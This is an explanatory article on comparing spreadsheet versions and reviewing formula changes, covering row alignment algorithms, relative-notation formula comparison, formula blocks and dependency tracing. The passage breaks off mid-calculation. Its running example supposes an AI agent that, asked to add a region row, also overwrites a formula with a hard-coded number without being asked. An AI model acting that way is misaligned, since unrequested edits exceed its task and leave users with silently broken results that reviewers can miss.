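# Spreadsheet comparison and the review of formula changes

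## Cells, formulas and recalculation

Spreadsheet comparison means finding the differences between two versions of a spreadsheet. People need it when a colleague sends back an edited budget, when an auditor compares this year's model with last year's, and now also when an AI system has edited a spreadsheet. It is harder than comparing two drafts of a letter because the grid displays numbers but not the formulas that produce them.

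A spreadsheet program such as Microsoft Excel or Google Sheets arranges data in a grid of cells. Letters label the columns and numbers label the rows, so B2 is the cell where column B meets row 2. One grid is a sheet, and a file of one or more sheets is a workbook. Some cells hold an entered value, a number or text that somebody typed or a program wrote. Others hold a formula, which starts with an equals sign and computes something. A cell with a formula displays the result (its calculated value), not the formula, so an entered 80 and a calculated 80 look the same on screen. To tell them apart, the reader has to select the cell and look at the formula bar, the strip where the formula appears (Microsoft, *Overview of formulas in Excel*).

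### A small budget

Here is a sheet with three sales regions, a total and a tax calculation. Columns B to E hold the quarterly figures, and column F holds the annual figures.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Region | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Year |
| **2** | North | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 100 |
| **3** | South | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| **4** | East | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 50 |
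| **5** | Total | | | | | 230 |
| **6** | | | | | | |
| **7** | | | | | | |
| **8** | Tax rate | 25% | | | | |
| **9** | After tax | 172.5 | | | | |

The twelve quarterly figures and the tax rate are entered values, and the other five numbers come from formulas. F2 contains =SUM(B2:E2), which adds North's four quarters, and F3 and F4 do the same for South and East. F5 contains =SUM(F2:F4), which gives 230. B9 contains =F5*(1-B8), which takes 25% off the total and leaves 172.5.

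B8 and F5 in that last formula are references, which means each points to a cell and takes its value. B2:E2 is a range, a block of cells written as its first and last cell with a colon between them. References are relative by default. If someone copies the formula in F2 down to F3, Excel changes =SUM(B2:E2) to =SUM(B3:E3), because it treats the range as the four cells to the left of the formula. Dollar signs, as in $B$8, make a reference absolute, so Excel doesn't change it when someone copies the formula.

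A cell that a formula refers to is a precedent, and the cell containing the formula is a dependent. Microsoft's *Display the relationships between formulas and cells* gives the example of =B5 in cell D10, where B5 is the precedent and D10 the dependent. These links form chains. F3 refers to South's first-quarter figure in B3, F5 refers to F3, and B9, the after-tax figure, refers to F5. B9 therefore depends on B3, although its formula doesn't refer to B3 directly. The values in F3, F5 and B9 are all downstream values of B3.

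These links are much easier to follow backwards than forwards. When a user selects F5, the formula bar shows F2:F4, but when they select F3, nothing in the cell refers to F5. *Computational Models of Spreadsheet Development* (2008), a paper about teaching spreadsheets, calls this a likely "conceptual mismatch" between the displayed values and the calculation beneath them: a user can see which cells a formula uses, but not which other formulas use its result. Hodnigg and Mittermeir (2008), in *Metrics-Based Spreadsheet Visualization*, distinguish three layers in any spreadsheet: the displayed values, the formulas, and the dependency graph, which is the network of links between cells regardless of their position on the page. People usually start reading at the value layer. The formula bar shows the formula layer one cell at a time, and only add-on tools show the whole graph.

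### How one edit reaches other cells

Suppose someone corrects South's first-quarter figure in B3 from 20 to 30. According to Microsoft's *Excel Recalculation*, a guide for programmers, Excel keeps a dependency tree, which records which cells depend on which, and uses it to build a calculation chain, which lists the formula cells in the order to calculate them. When the new number is entered, Excel marks all the cells that depend on B3 directly or indirectly, here F3, F5 and B9, as "dirty", meaning that they need recalculating. It then recalculates them in order to give 90, 240 and 180, so four cells have changed, including B3. Excel does not recalculate F2 and F4, which are for North and East, because they do not depend on B3.

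Excel normally recalculates formulas as soon as an input changes. Microsoft's *Change formula recalculation, iteration, or precision in Excel* also describes a manual mode, useful for large, slow workbooks, in which formulas keep their old results until the user asks for a recalculation. In that mode, someone can edit an input and see no results change. At every recalculation, Excel also recomputes a few "volatile" functions, such as TODAY and RANDBETWEEN (which returns a random number), and everything that depends on them. Two copies of a workbook can therefore show different results even though nobody edited either copy.

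Inserting a row also triggers a recalculation, and unlike typing a number, it rewrites formulas. If a formula refers to B2 and someone inserts a row above row 2, the data in B2 moves to B3, and the program changes the formula to match. This is usually what the user wants, but it can go wrong when a formula refers to a range.

### An agent adds a region

In a spreadsheet, an AI agent is a language model that carries out a request by reading and editing the workbook in several steps. Such agents are now ordinary office software. Excel's built-in assistant, Copilot, starts in a mode that edits the workbook directly, according to Microsoft's *Get started with Copilot in Excel*, and Anthropic's *Use Claude for Excel* describes an add-in that also changes values and formulas in the open file. Excel's agent became generally available on the web in December 2025 and on Windows in January 2026, according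 to tmobrien (2026) in *Agent Mode in Excel is now generally available on desktop*, on Microsoft's Excel blog. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* that when an agent writes software, the code is separate from the running program, whereas in a spreadsheet the agent's decisions go straight into the cells that the user has to answer for.

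Someone might start again from the original budget, with South at 20 a quarter, and ask an agent to add a fourth region, West, below East, with 10 in each quarter. The agent inserts a new row 5, fills in the label and the four numbers, and gives the row a sum of 40. Everything from the old row 5 down moves down one row. Without being asked, the agent also replaces the formula in F3 with the number 80.

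| Result | Before | After | Value shown | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North, year | F2: =SUM(B2:E2) | F2: =SUM(B2:E2) | 100 | 100 |
| South, year | F3: =SUM(B3:E3) | F3: 80 | 80 | 80 |
| East, year | F4: =SUM(B4:E4) | F4: =SUM(B4:E4) | 50 | 50 |
| West, year | – | F5: =SUM(B5:E5) | 40 | 40 |
| Total | F5: =SUM(F2:F4) | F6: =SUM(F2:F4) | 230 | 270 |
| After tax | B9: =F5*(1-B8) | B10: =F6*(1-B9) | 172.5 | 202.5 |

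The total has moved to F6, but it still adds up only three regions. The after-tax result, now in B10, still shows 172.5 but should show 202.5, which is 270 less a quarter.

Excel expands a range when a new row is inserted between the range's first and last cells, but row 5 was inserted just below the last one. Had the agent put West between South and East, the range would have become F2:F5 and the total would have been right. Microsoft's *SUM function* recommends ranges over formulas such as =A1+B1+C1 because a range adjusts to rows inserted inside it, and warns that a formula that fails to adjust leaves "incomplete results that you might not catch". Dollar signs wouldn't have helped, because they determine how a reference changes when someone copies the formula and have no effect when someone inserts a row, as *Kale* (Coblenz, Yim and colleagues, 2026) explains.

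People often leave newly added rows or columns out of a formula's range. Coblenz and colleagues built Kale, a prototype spreadsheet that restricts what a reference can point to, and tested it against Google Sheets. In one task, participants wrote totals and averages for a table of training courses, then added new courses, including some at the top and bottom. Of the 12 people using Google Sheets, 7 submitted a formula that missed some of the new rows. Four of those seven had noticed the problem and tried to fix it, but extended the range at only one end. In another task, 10 of the 12 left a student average that omitted a newly added project column. Participants in the full study were 18 to 27 years old and many were students, so the exact rates may not apply to accountants.

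Still, accountants evidently know the problem. *Excel, what's occurrin' 3* (Hurst, 2025), written for the British accountancy institute ICAEW, describes a profit-sharing sheet that grew from two partners to four. The new rows went in directly above the total, and the four shares of 21 appeared to add up to 42.

Excel has two features that can help when a formula leaves out neighbouring cells, but neither protects the budget in this example. The first marks such a formula with a small green triangle. Hurst shows that the warning appears when the omitted neighbour contains a typed number, but not when it contains a formula. West's row sum in F5 is a formula, so no triangle appears. Typing 40 there would have been worse, but more likely to trigger the warning. The second is an option that extends a formula automatically when someone adds data at the end of a range. MrExcel's *Problem With Two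 AutoSum* says that it "relies on an arcane set of rules": there must already be three consecutive cells, and somebody has to type something into the next one. The budget has three, so Excel might correct the total if a person typed a figure into F5. The example assumes that the agent's edit does not trigger this feature.

It also assumes that the agent inserts the row with Excel's own command. An agent can instead edit the file with program code, and then even the helpful rewriting of references may not happen. openpyxl, a Python library for handling Excel files, inserts rows without adjusting any formulas and leaves that job to whoever writes the code (*Inserting and deleting rows and columns, moving ranges of cells*). In the budget, the after-tax formula would move down to B10 but remain =F5*(1-B8). F5 would now contain West's 40, and B8 would be empty, which counts as zero, so the after-tax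 income of the whole business would come out at 40. Somebody would probably notice that error. *Spreadsheet-RL* (2026), which trains language models on spreadsheet tasks, gives shifting row numbers as one reason to supply agents with spreadsheet commands, so that they don't have to recreate the rules in Python each time.

The 80 in F3 is a different kind of fault. It is hard-coded, meaning that a fixed number sits where a formula belongs. This does no visible harm at first, because 80 is the right answer. But suppose someone repairs the total so that it includes West, and South's first quarter then rises from 20 to 30. The after-tax result should rise from 202.5 to 210, but it will stay at 202.5 because no formula uses South's quarters any more. *MBABench* (2026), a test of AI agents on finance spreadsheets, describes a related problem with rates typed into formulas. When the rate changes,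 someone has to find and edit every formula that uses it. Agents are prone to hard-coding because they can easily compute an answer in Python and paste it in. One set of agent instructions in *Skill Transfer* (2026) tells the agent to write Excel formulas instead, so that the workbook still updates when its source cells change.

### The reviewer's three questions

Whoever checks the West edit needs to find out which cells the agent edited, which calculations changed, and which results changed or should have changed.

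The agent edited seven cells: the six in the new row and F3. A reviewer who asked for a new row will look there and may miss F3, which is two rows above it. Comparing the old and new sheets address by address does not help either, because the insertion moved the total, the tax rate and the after-tax figure, so all three will look like edits. The comparison must first match the old rows to the new ones, a step known as alignment.

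The text of a formula is a poor guide to whether its calculation has changed. The after-tax formula changed from =F5*(1-B8) to =F6*(1-B9) but still does the same calculation. The text of the total formula is unchanged, but the formula is now wrong because the table has grown. F3 no longer contains a formula, though its value is still 80. Relative notation, which writes references as offsets from the formula's own cell, removes some of this confusion.

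Every number in the old sheet (100, 80, 50, 230, 25% and 172.5) reappears in the new one, and only West's row is new. Judged by values alone, the edit looks correct, but the dependency graph has two breaks. No formula uses South's quarterly figures, and West's feed only F5, which no other formula uses. A list of changed values will omit 230 and 172.5 because they stayed the same, even though both should have changed. To see this, the reviewer has to know that the total is supposed to cover every region. The label "Total" suggests this, but no formula in the workbook encodes it.

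## Matching cells and formulas between two versions

The simplest way to compare two versions of a sheet is to check A1 against A1, A2 against A2, and so on. For the budget, this works through row 4 and finds one difference, the overwritten formula in F3. From row 5 down, the cells no longer line up because of the new West row.

| Row | Old version | New version | Cells flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
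| 3 | South, formula in F3 | South, 80 in F3 | 1 |
| 5 | Total | West | 6 |
| 6 | (empty) | Total | 2 |
| 8 | Tax rate | (empty) | 2 |
| 9 | After tax | Tax rate | 2 |
| 10 | (empty) | After tax | 2 |

The comparison flags 15 cells, although the agent edited only seven. It also describes the changes wrongly, showing the Total row as having become West and the after-tax figure as having become the tax rate. A reader can work out what happened in a sheet this small, but not in a large one. A single inserted row can produce 10,000 reported changes, according to *Comparing Spreadsheets* (Meerkerk, 2019), a Delft master's thesis on the design of a comparison tool called CompareXL. Meerkerk first tried ten existing tools, including Microsoft Spreadsheet Compare, and found only three that detected inserted rows or columns.

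AI systems that check other AI systems' work face the same problem. *DUET* (2026) develops two kinds of agents together, one to solve spreadsheet tasks and one to grade the results. One grader's instructions describe a "cell-by-cell diff" of the output against the input as its "primary instrument". The grader must confirm that the requested change was made and nothing else changed. If it compares cells by address, the overwritten formula in F3 will be one of 15 differences, eight of which are only cells that have moved.

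Running an ordinary text comparison on the files themselves doesn't help, because an Excel file is a compressed bundle of XML text files that Excel can rearrange between saves. In Meerkerk's example, Excel may store the word "hello" directly in a sheet where it occurs once, but if it occurs ten times, Excel may move it to a shared list and store only pointers to it. A comparison program therefore has to read the cells from both files before working out which rows correspond.

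### Aligning the rows

The Unix program diff, which dates from the 1970s, solves the one-dimensional version of this problem by comparing text files line by line. It finds the longest common subsequence of two files, which is the longest series of lines that appears in both in the same order, though not necessarily next to each other. It treats the lines in this subsequence as matched, the other lines in the old file as deleted, and the other lines in the new file as inserted.

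Here is the calculation for the labels in rows 2 to 5 of the old budget and rows 2 to 6 of the new one.

| Old ↓ New → | (start) | North | South | East | West | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **(start)** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **North** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **South** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **East** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Each entry is the length of the longest common subsequence of the two lists up to that point. If the two labels match, the entry is one more than the entry diagonally up and to the left. Otherwise, it is the larger of the entries above it and to its left.

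The 4 in the bottom right corner means that four rows match. The program works back from that corner to find them. The Total labels match, so it pairs those rows and moves diagonally to the 3 in the cell for old East and new West. Those labels differ, and the entry to the left is also 3, so it moves left and leaves West unpaired. It then pairs East, South and North. West is therefore the inserted row, and the old row 5 is paired with the new row 6.

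Labels are enough to match rows here, but many sheets repeat their labels or have none, so a general tool has to compare whole rows. If it looks only for exact matches, it won't match the two versions of the South row, because one cell changed. It would instead report a deleted South row and a different South row inserted in its place.

CompareXL avoids this problem by making two passes. It first computes a number (a hash) for each cell from its formula, or from its value if the cell has no formula. It multiplies each hash by the cell's column number and adds up the results to get a fingerprint for the row. The multiplication ensures that a 42 in column A and a 42 in column B produce different fingerprints. There are about 4.3 billion possible fingerprints, so different rows rarely share one. CompareXL then finds the longest common subsequence of the two lists of fingerprints and sets the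 matched rows aside.

In the budget, seven of the nine old rows would match on this pass. South and Total would be left over in the old version, and South, West and Total in the new one. Total is left over because CompareXL hashes formulas in relative notation, and the total's formula now reaches one row further up. The program then matches the leftover rows by similarity. It counts an empty cell as half a match, because Meerkerk found that rows with many empty cells otherwise paired up wrongly. South pairs with South. The old Total pairs with the new Total because they share a label and four empty cells, while the old Total has nothing in common with West. West is again identified as the inserted row.

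An alignment is still a guess about which edits were made. If someone inserts an empty row between the two empty rows of the budget, nothing in the file shows which of the three is new. If someone deletes a row and inserts another in the same place, the result may be identical to typing over every cell. Meerkerk chose to report such cases as typed-over cells, because a deletion and an insertion at the same spot would confuse the reader. The same ambiguity affects any tool that works from saved versions, including SheetGit, an Excel add-in by Macedo et al.

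### Rows and columns together

Suppose the agent had also inserted a column of regional managers' names after column A. Every non-empty row would then differ from its old version, so fingerprints couldn't match them. The program would have to match rows by how much they have in common, but that depends on how the columns line up, and lining up the columns depends on which rows match.

*GriTS* (2022), a paper on how to score software that recovers table structure, makes matching manageable by requiring matched cells to keep their vertical and horizontal order. If one cell is above another in the old grid, its match must be above the other's match in the new grid, and the same applies to left and right.

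*SheetDiff* (Chambers, Erwig and Luckey, 2010) describes a prototype meant to present the changes between two spreadsheets concisely. Meerkerk explains that it uses a greedy algorithm. It finds the row and the column with the most differing cells and tries four edits on the old sheet: delete that row, delete that column, insert the new version's row, or insert the new version's column. It keeps the edit that leaves the fewest differences and repeats the process until the sheets are similar enough. It then lists the remaining differences cell by cell. This would work on the budget in one step, because row 5 has six differing cells, more than any other row, and inserting the new row 5 leaves differences only in F3 and the rewritten text of the after-tax formula.

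The trouble with taking the best next step is that it can lead away from the best overall answer. SheetDiff sometimes inserts a row and then deletes it again, and it may never finish. Harutyunyan and colleagues (2012) therefore proposed another algorithm, RowColAlign, which extends the table method above to two dimensions. For each pair of an old row *i* and a new row *j*, it first finds the longest common subsequence of their cells. The length of that subsequence is the pair's score, *s*(*i*, *j*). It then fills in a table of rows by the rule

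*L*(*i*, *j*) = max{ *L*(*i*−1, *j*), *L*(*i*, *j*−1), *L*(*i*−1, *j*−1) + *s*(*i*, *j*) }

The program can skip an old row, skip a new row, or pair the two and add their score to the total. It does the same for columns, then removes unmatched rows and columns and compares the remaining cells one by one. If a matched pair of rows is mostly different, it reports one edit to the row instead of many edits to cells.

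Harutyunyan and colleagues tested both algorithms with what they call a planted model, in which a program generates random spreadsheets and then mutates them at random. They varied the size of the sheet, the number of different symbols a cell could contain, and the probabilities of deleting a row or column and of changing a cell. Because the program made the edits, they knew the right answer exactly. On the hardest sheets, which were large and heavily edited, Meerkerk reports that SheetDiff had error rates of 52%, 60% and 96%, depending on the number of symbols. RowColAlign made no errors on these sheets or on the easier ones.

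This is strong evidence that RowColAlign is better than SheetDiff at the problem they are both designed for, but much weaker evidence about office workbooks. The generator makes the same kinds of edits that RowColAlign detects, which are deleted rows, deleted columns and changed cells. It never sorts a table, moves a block or fills a formula down a column. The test grids contain no formulas, so inserting a row never rewrites one. Real sheets are also repetitive in ways that random ones aren't. A budget with twelve identical months allows many equally good alignments, but the person who made the edit would accept only one. Filling the grids from a small set of symbols imitates some of that repetition, but not the way people arrange it.

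RowColAlign is also slow. For a sheet with *n* rows and *n* columns, its running time grows with the fourth power of *n*, so doubling both dimensions makes it take 16 times as long. CompareXL uses a modified version of it, but only on the rows left over after a first pass. When someone has inserted both a row and a column, that pass removes few or no rows, and the slow algorithm has to process all or nearly all of the sheet. Five of the six Excel users who tried CompareXL rated its handling of row and column changes only "sometimes correct", and all the failures came from edits that combined the two.

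### Deciding whether a formula changed

Once the program has matched the cells, it must determine which formulas differ. F3 is an easy case because the old cell contains a formula and the new one contains a number.

The total and the after-tax figure are harder. A reviewer would want a warning about the total in F6, because its formula is still =SUM(F2:F4), but not about the after-tax formula in B10, which changed from =F5*(1-B8) to =F6*(1-B9) only because the cells moved. A program that compares the literal text of the formulas misses F6 and flags B10.

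Comparing formulas in relative notation, which Excel can display as R1C1 style, handles both cases correctly. In F5, the range F2:F4 ran from three rows above the formula to one row above it, or -3 to -1. In F6, the same range runs from -4 to -2, so the program flags the formula. The after-tax formula refers in both versions to the cell directly above it and to the cell four rows up and four columns to the right, so the program does not flag it.

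But this is partly luck. Suppose the old budget also had a line in row 10 for North's income after tax, with the formula =F2*(1-B8). The insertion moves the formula to B11, and Excel correctly changes it to =F2*(1-B9). North's annual figure, in F2, was eight rows above the formula and is now nine rows above it, so a comparison in relative notation raises a false alarm. The same happens to any formula below the new row that correctly refers to a cell above that row. References with dollar signs also cause false alarms. In R1C1 style, $B$8 is row 8, column 2, and the insertion changes it to row 9, column 2 in every formula that uses the tax rate.

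CompareXL avoids these alarms by using the alignment to translate references. It changes the old formula's references as Excel would after the detected insertions, deletions and sheet renames, then compares the result with the new formula. With a new row 5, =F5*(1-B8) translates to =F6*(1-B9), which matches the new formula in B10. The formula for North also translates correctly. =SUM(F2:F4) stays the same because the new row is below its range, so the program does not flag the total.

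| Method | F6: total, range too short | B10: after tax, still right | B11: North after tax, still right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal text | Missed | False alarm | False alarm |
| Relative notation | Flagged | Cleared | False alarm |
| Translated references | Missed | Cleared | Cleared |

Meerkerk wants a comparison to report only what somebody changed by hand, not the consequences. By that standard, not flagging F6 is correct, since nobody edited the total. The rule is sensible for a colleague's careful edits, but it hides errors where somebody should have changed a formula and didn't.

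No method that looks only at distances can tell F6 from B11, because both formulas are now one row further from the cells they refer to. They differ because a total is supposed to include every region and North's income is not. A tool could still combine the methods and list the formulas that pass the translation test but no longer match in relative notation. Nobody rewrote these formulas, but a row or column has come between each one and something it refers to. In the extended budget, the list would contain two formulas, one of which is wrong. It would be much longer for a large sheet with many fixed references.

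### Formula blocks

Relative notation can also be used to group cells. In the old budget, the formulas in F2, F3 and F4 differ as text, but in relative notation they are all the same formula, which adds up the four cells to the left. Neighbouring cells with the same relative formula make up a formula block. If someone writes a formula and fills it down 1,000 rows, a comparison can list the change as one new block instead of 1,000 new cells.

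*An approach for the automated risk assessment of structural differences between spreadsheets* (Hunt, 2009) proposes DiffXL, a comparison method for auditors and risk managers that is also based on blocks. It divides each sheet into rectangles of cells that either share a formula in relative notation or contain no formula. For each rectangle, it stores the position, the size and either the formula or, if the cells hold entered values, a checksum, which is a short number computed from all the values. The checksum can show that a value changed but not which one, so the program has to reopen both files to find the cell. Because the list of rectangles contains checksums in place of the entered values, an auditor can send it to someone else without revealing the figures.

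For column F of the budget, leaving out the heading, the two lists would look like this.

| Version | Cells | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Old | F2:F4 | Add up the four cells to the left |
| Old | F5 | Add up this column, from -3 to -1 |
| New | F2 | Add up the four cells to the left |
| New | F3 | Entered value |
| New | F4:F5 | Add up the four cells to the left |
| New | F6 | Add up this column, from -4 to -2 |

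The 80 in F3 is now hard to overlook because it splits a block in two. The list also helps with checking the total. In *Now You're Thinking With Structures*, Koch (2018) distinguishes a formula group, called a formula block here, from a reference group, the set of cells to which one reference in the block's formula points. The total's reference group is F2:F4. It ends halfway through the block F4:F5, so it includes East's annual sum but not West's, although both cells do the same calculation. Koch notes that the two kinds of group don't have to coincide, so the mismatch doesn't prove there is an error, but it is a good reason to check the total's range.

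Breaks in a block can be intentional. Koch's example is a car loan whose interest formula multiplies the balance by 5% in the first three years and by 7% in the other five. The break, visible only in the formulas, could be a mistake or a real rise in the rate. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of AI agents that build financial spreadsheets, asks for identical formulas across a row and across similar blocks, with a visible mark wherever a break is deliberate. If agents followed that rule, a reviewer could treat every unmarked break as suspect.

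A block without breaks can still be wrong. Suppose someone adds an after-tax column to the old budget, types =F2*(1-B8) into G2 and fills it down, forgetting the dollar signs. The three formulas are identical in relative notation, but G3 takes its tax rate from B9, which contains the after-tax income, and shows -13,720. G4 takes its rate from B10, which is empty, and shows East's full 50, untaxed. Somebody would notice G3, but G4 is the kind of error that *MBABench-2.0* warns about, where a copied formula picks up the wrong data and Excel shows no error.

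CompareXL groups its results more simply, by combining adjacent changed cells into one range if they had the same type of edit (insertion, change or deletion). In one pair of large workbooks, this reduced 2,894,664 changes to 325 entries. However, the cells in a range may have little else in common. If an agent rewrites 1,000 neighbouring formulas and gets one wrong, all 1,000 will appear as a single changed range, and the reader has to expand it to find the error. Blocks based on relative notation would split the range at that cell.

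FormulaMatch, by Jansen and colleagues, goes furthest in this direction, according to Meerkerk's description. It ignores data and layout, reduces each version to its distinct formulas in relative notation, and pairs up the most similar ones. One of the models they studied had about 100,000 formulas, and moving a single cell in such a model can change thousands of them. The pairing worked well when both versions had the same number of distinct formulas, but versions with added or removed formulas needed a more elaborate matching procedure.

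### Moves, sorts, renamed sheets and rewritten formulas

All the alignment methods so far assume that rows and columns stay in order, so they fail when somebody moves cells. Meerkerk cut a block of ten cells and pasted it elsewhere in the sheet. None of the ten existing tools recognised the move, and the ones that compared individual cells correctly reported ten deletions and ten insertions. CompareXL doesn't detect moves either. According to Meerkerk, Schmitz and colleagues assume that a whole area has moved if the formula from a changed cell appears elsewhere with the same cells around it. This rule of thumb seems reasonable for a distinctive block, but a workbook with a nearly identical sheet for each month will have many places that match.

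Sorting is worse because it can reorder every row at once. If someone sorts the three regions in the old budget by annual sales, smallest first, the order changes from North, South, East to East, South, North. The longest common subsequence of the two lists contains only one region, so a comparison will report the other two as removed and added back.

The remedy is to match rows by a key, a column whose entries identify each row, instead of by their order. Databases do this, and so does SmartDiff, a tool for comparing large tables presented in *Illuminating Patterns of Divergence* (2025). With the region's name as the key, comparing the sorted budget with the original shows only the change in order. But someone has to choose the key, and its entries must be unique. If an agent renames East to "Eastern", the comparison will show East as deleted and Eastern as inserted. In some sheets, row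 order also affects the calculations. A running balance, for instance, refers to the row above, so sorting the rows can change the results.

Renamed sheets are easier to match. CompareXL first pairs sheets with the same name, then pairs the rest by an identifier that Excel stores in the file and keeps when a sheet is renamed. DiffXL also relies on an internal name that users don't normally see. Without such a match, a comparison would report one deleted sheet, one new sheet, and a change in each formula that uses the old name. CompareXL will still treat a renamed sheet as new if a program rebuilds the file without the identifier. If someone swaps the names of two sheets, CompareXL will pair them incorrectly because it checks names first.

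The last difficulty arises when someone rewrites a formula without changing what it calculates. An agent might tidy the after-tax formula from =F5*(1-B8) to =F5-F5*B8. The two are equal for any total and tax rate, but comparisons using literal text, relative notation or translated references all flag the change.

A tool could use algebra to check whether both versions reduce to the same expression, which would work here. It could also calculate both with sample numbers. With a total of 200 and a rate of 10%, for example, both give 180. One different result would prove that the formulas differ, but no number of matching results proves that they are the same. The tool also has to vary the inputs, since the 80 in F3 matches the result of the formula it replaced until one of South's quarters changes. Excel's LAMBDA function lets users define functions that call themselves, which makes formulas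 as powerful as a general programming language. No program can determine whether two formulas are equivalent in every case in such a language.

A reviewer may not want a tool to hide a rewrite such as changing =SUM(F2:F4) to =F2+F3+F4. The two formulas give the same total as long as all three cells contain numbers, but if F3 contains a word, SUM skips it, while the plus signs produce an error. If someone later inserts a row inside the range, only SUM includes the new cell, so the totals may differ.

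### CompareXL on real workbooks

Meerkerk tested CompareXL on files that the planted model can't reproduce. To test correctness, the thesis uses the Enron Error Corpus, a collection of workbooks from the energy company Enron in which each faulty version has a corrected counterpart and a record of the cells that changed. The corpus lists 31 corrections in 28 files, and CompareXL detected 29 of them. It missed a changed formula, which it reported as a changed value, and a reference to a different file, which it didn't check.

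The detected corrections include all 12 range errors, but in these cases somebody had edited the range and so changed the formula. Nobody edited the range in the West error, so this result offers little reassurance for the budget. The test also counted only whether the known correction appeared in the results, not how many false changes appeared with it, which matters nearly as much to a reviewer.

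A larger test covered 1,973 pairs of workbooks from three collections. CompareXL finished 1,868 comparisons, stopped with an error on 97, and exceeded a five-minute limit on 8. Most of the completed comparisons took less than a tenth of a second. Meerkerk didn't check whether the results were correct, so the test shows that the program can process a wide variety of files but doesn't measure its accuracy on them.

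Of 16 comparisons between two versions of a very large workbook, 13 finished within an hour. Meerkerk then compared the first version of each of the other three workbooks with itself, and each of those comparisons took less than a minute. The program therefore got stuck because the two versions were so different, not because the files were large.

### Ranking changes by risk

Even with a correct list of changes, the reviewer has to decide what to read first. DiffXL therefore suggests a risk level for each type of change, which the user can adjust. Hunt rates a sorted range as low risk, a changed header as medium, and a new or deleted sheet as high. A number that has turned into text is also high risk, since it looks the same on screen but SUM leaves it out. Hunt considers moving a whole block fairly safe, but not replacing a formula with a fixed number. Hunt says this typically happens when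 somebody overwrites a formula to get around a known error in the source data and saves the file, after which the results are likely to be wrong.

This would rightly put the budget's F3 near the top of the list. But Hunt gives only a worked example and doesn't count the errors found or missed, so the ranking is one practitioner's judgement, not a measured result. Hunt also admits that the overall assessment is subjective, and asks whether three low-risk changes add up to a low, medium or high risk. The ranking depends on the type of change, not on what the cell feeds, so an overwritten formula gets the same rating whether the whole after-tax result depends on it or nothing does.

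## Tracing an edit to the results that depend on it

To rank an overwritten formula by its effect, a tool has to identify the results that depend on it, which it can do from the dependency graph. Every cell is a point in the graph, and a link runs from each precedent to its dependent. In the original budget, each of the three regional sums has four incoming links, the total has three, and the after-tax figure has two (from F5 and B8), so there are 17 links in all.

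To find the downstream values of an edited cell, a program follows the links forward from it, usually with a breadth-first search:

1. Put the edited cell in a queue.
2. Take the first cell from the queue and find every formula that refers to it, either directly or as part of a range.
3. Add those formula cells to the results and to the end of the queue, but skip any that are already in the results.
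4. Go back to step 2, and stop when the queue is empty.

Here is the search for E2, North's last quarter.

| Cell taken from the queue | Formulas that refer to it | Results so far |
|---|---|---|
| E2 | F2 (through B2:E2) | F2 |
| F2 | F5 (through F2:F4) | F2, F5 |
| F5 | B9 | F2, F5, B9 |
| B9 | none | F2, F5, B9 |

Step 3 skips known cells because two routes can lead to the same formula. Skipping them also ensures that the search ends if there is a circular reference, a formula that depends on itself.

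On large workbooks the search can be slow. *Efficient and Compact Spreadsheet Formula Graphs* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) examined 2,831 large workbooks from Enron and the code-sharing site GitHub. A single cell had up to 300,000 dependents, and a single chain had up to 200,000 links. Neighbouring formulas tend to repeat a pattern, so the paper's method combines their links to speed up the search. In the budget, one link from B2:E4 to F2:F4, with a note that each sum reads the four cells to its left, can replace twelve separate links. The program can use the note to work out that E2 feeds only F2. Compression left 5% of the links in the Enron files and 1.9% in the GitHub files, where the original count treated a reference to a range as one link. The slowest search fell from 48.9 seconds to 0.17. These searches started from the cell with the most dependents or the longest chain in each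 file, so the search after a typical edit would take less time.

A graph built from the text of the formulas can be incomplete. Excel's INDIRECT function turns text into a reference, so a formula may read F2 or F3 depending on what another cell contains. Excel has to calculate the formula to determine which cell it reads.

An edit doesn't always change the values downstream of it. If someone adds 20 to North's last quarter and takes 20 off its third, F2 still comes to 100, so the total and the after-tax figure stay the same. GRID's *Recalculation algorithm* describes a spreadsheet calculation engine that skips a formula if every route to it from the edited cells passes through a cell whose value came out unchanged. A reviewer can use the graph to find the results an edit could change, then compare values to see which of them did.

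### Edits and consequences

If someone raises North's last quarter from 40 to 60 in the original budget and cuts the tax rate from 25% to 20%, five cells display different numbers.

| Cell | Before | After | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2, North Q4 | 40 | 60 | Edit |
| F2, North year | 100 | 120 | Consequence |
| F5, total | 230 | 250 | Consequence |
| B8, tax rate | 25% | 20% | Edit |
| B9, after tax | 172.5 | 200 | Consequence |

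An edit changes an entered value or a formula. A consequence is a new result from a formula that nobody changed. Hunt makes the same distinction, defining a structural change to exclude changes in the calculated value of an existing formula. Once a program has aligned the two versions, it can sort most changes into edits and consequences by checking whether the cell's entered value or formula differs.

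A list that mixes edits with their consequences becomes harder to review as the workbook grows. One edit to a cell with 300,000 dependents could produce 300,001 lines, and the only change that somebody typed might be anywhere among them. The consequences are also redundant, because a reviewer who has accepted the new figure for North and knows that the formulas are sound doesn't need to approve the new total separately.

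A comparison should still show the consequences of an edit. If somebody types 600 for North instead of 60, the edit takes up one line, but the after-tax figure jumps from 172.5 to 592.5 at the old tax rate. A reviewer who knows the business will probably notice the jump before the typo. So it makes sense to list the edits first and attach to each one the results it changed, starting with those at the end of a chain, such as B9.

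Some changes fit neither category, such as new results from volatile functions or from formulas linked to other files. These need a separate list because no edit in the workbook accounts for them.

### Several edits, one result

The result in B9 is hard to attribute to one edit because it depends on both. Hunt notes that in many organisations nobody can tell whether a changed value comes from new data, changed calculations or both. With the old version, a reviewer can find out by making each edit on its own and recalculating.

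| Edits made | Total | Tax rate | After tax | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 230 | 25% | 172.5 | – |
| North's sales only | 250 | 25% | 187.5 | +15 |
| Tax rate only | 230 | 20% | 184 | +11.5 |
| Both | 250 | 20% | 200 | +27.5 |

The separate effects add up to 26.5, which is 1 short of the actual change. The calculation shows where the 1 comes from:

- North's extra 20, taxed at the old rate, adds 20 × 0.75 = 15.
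- The rate cut, applied to the old total, adds 230 × 0.05 = 11.5.
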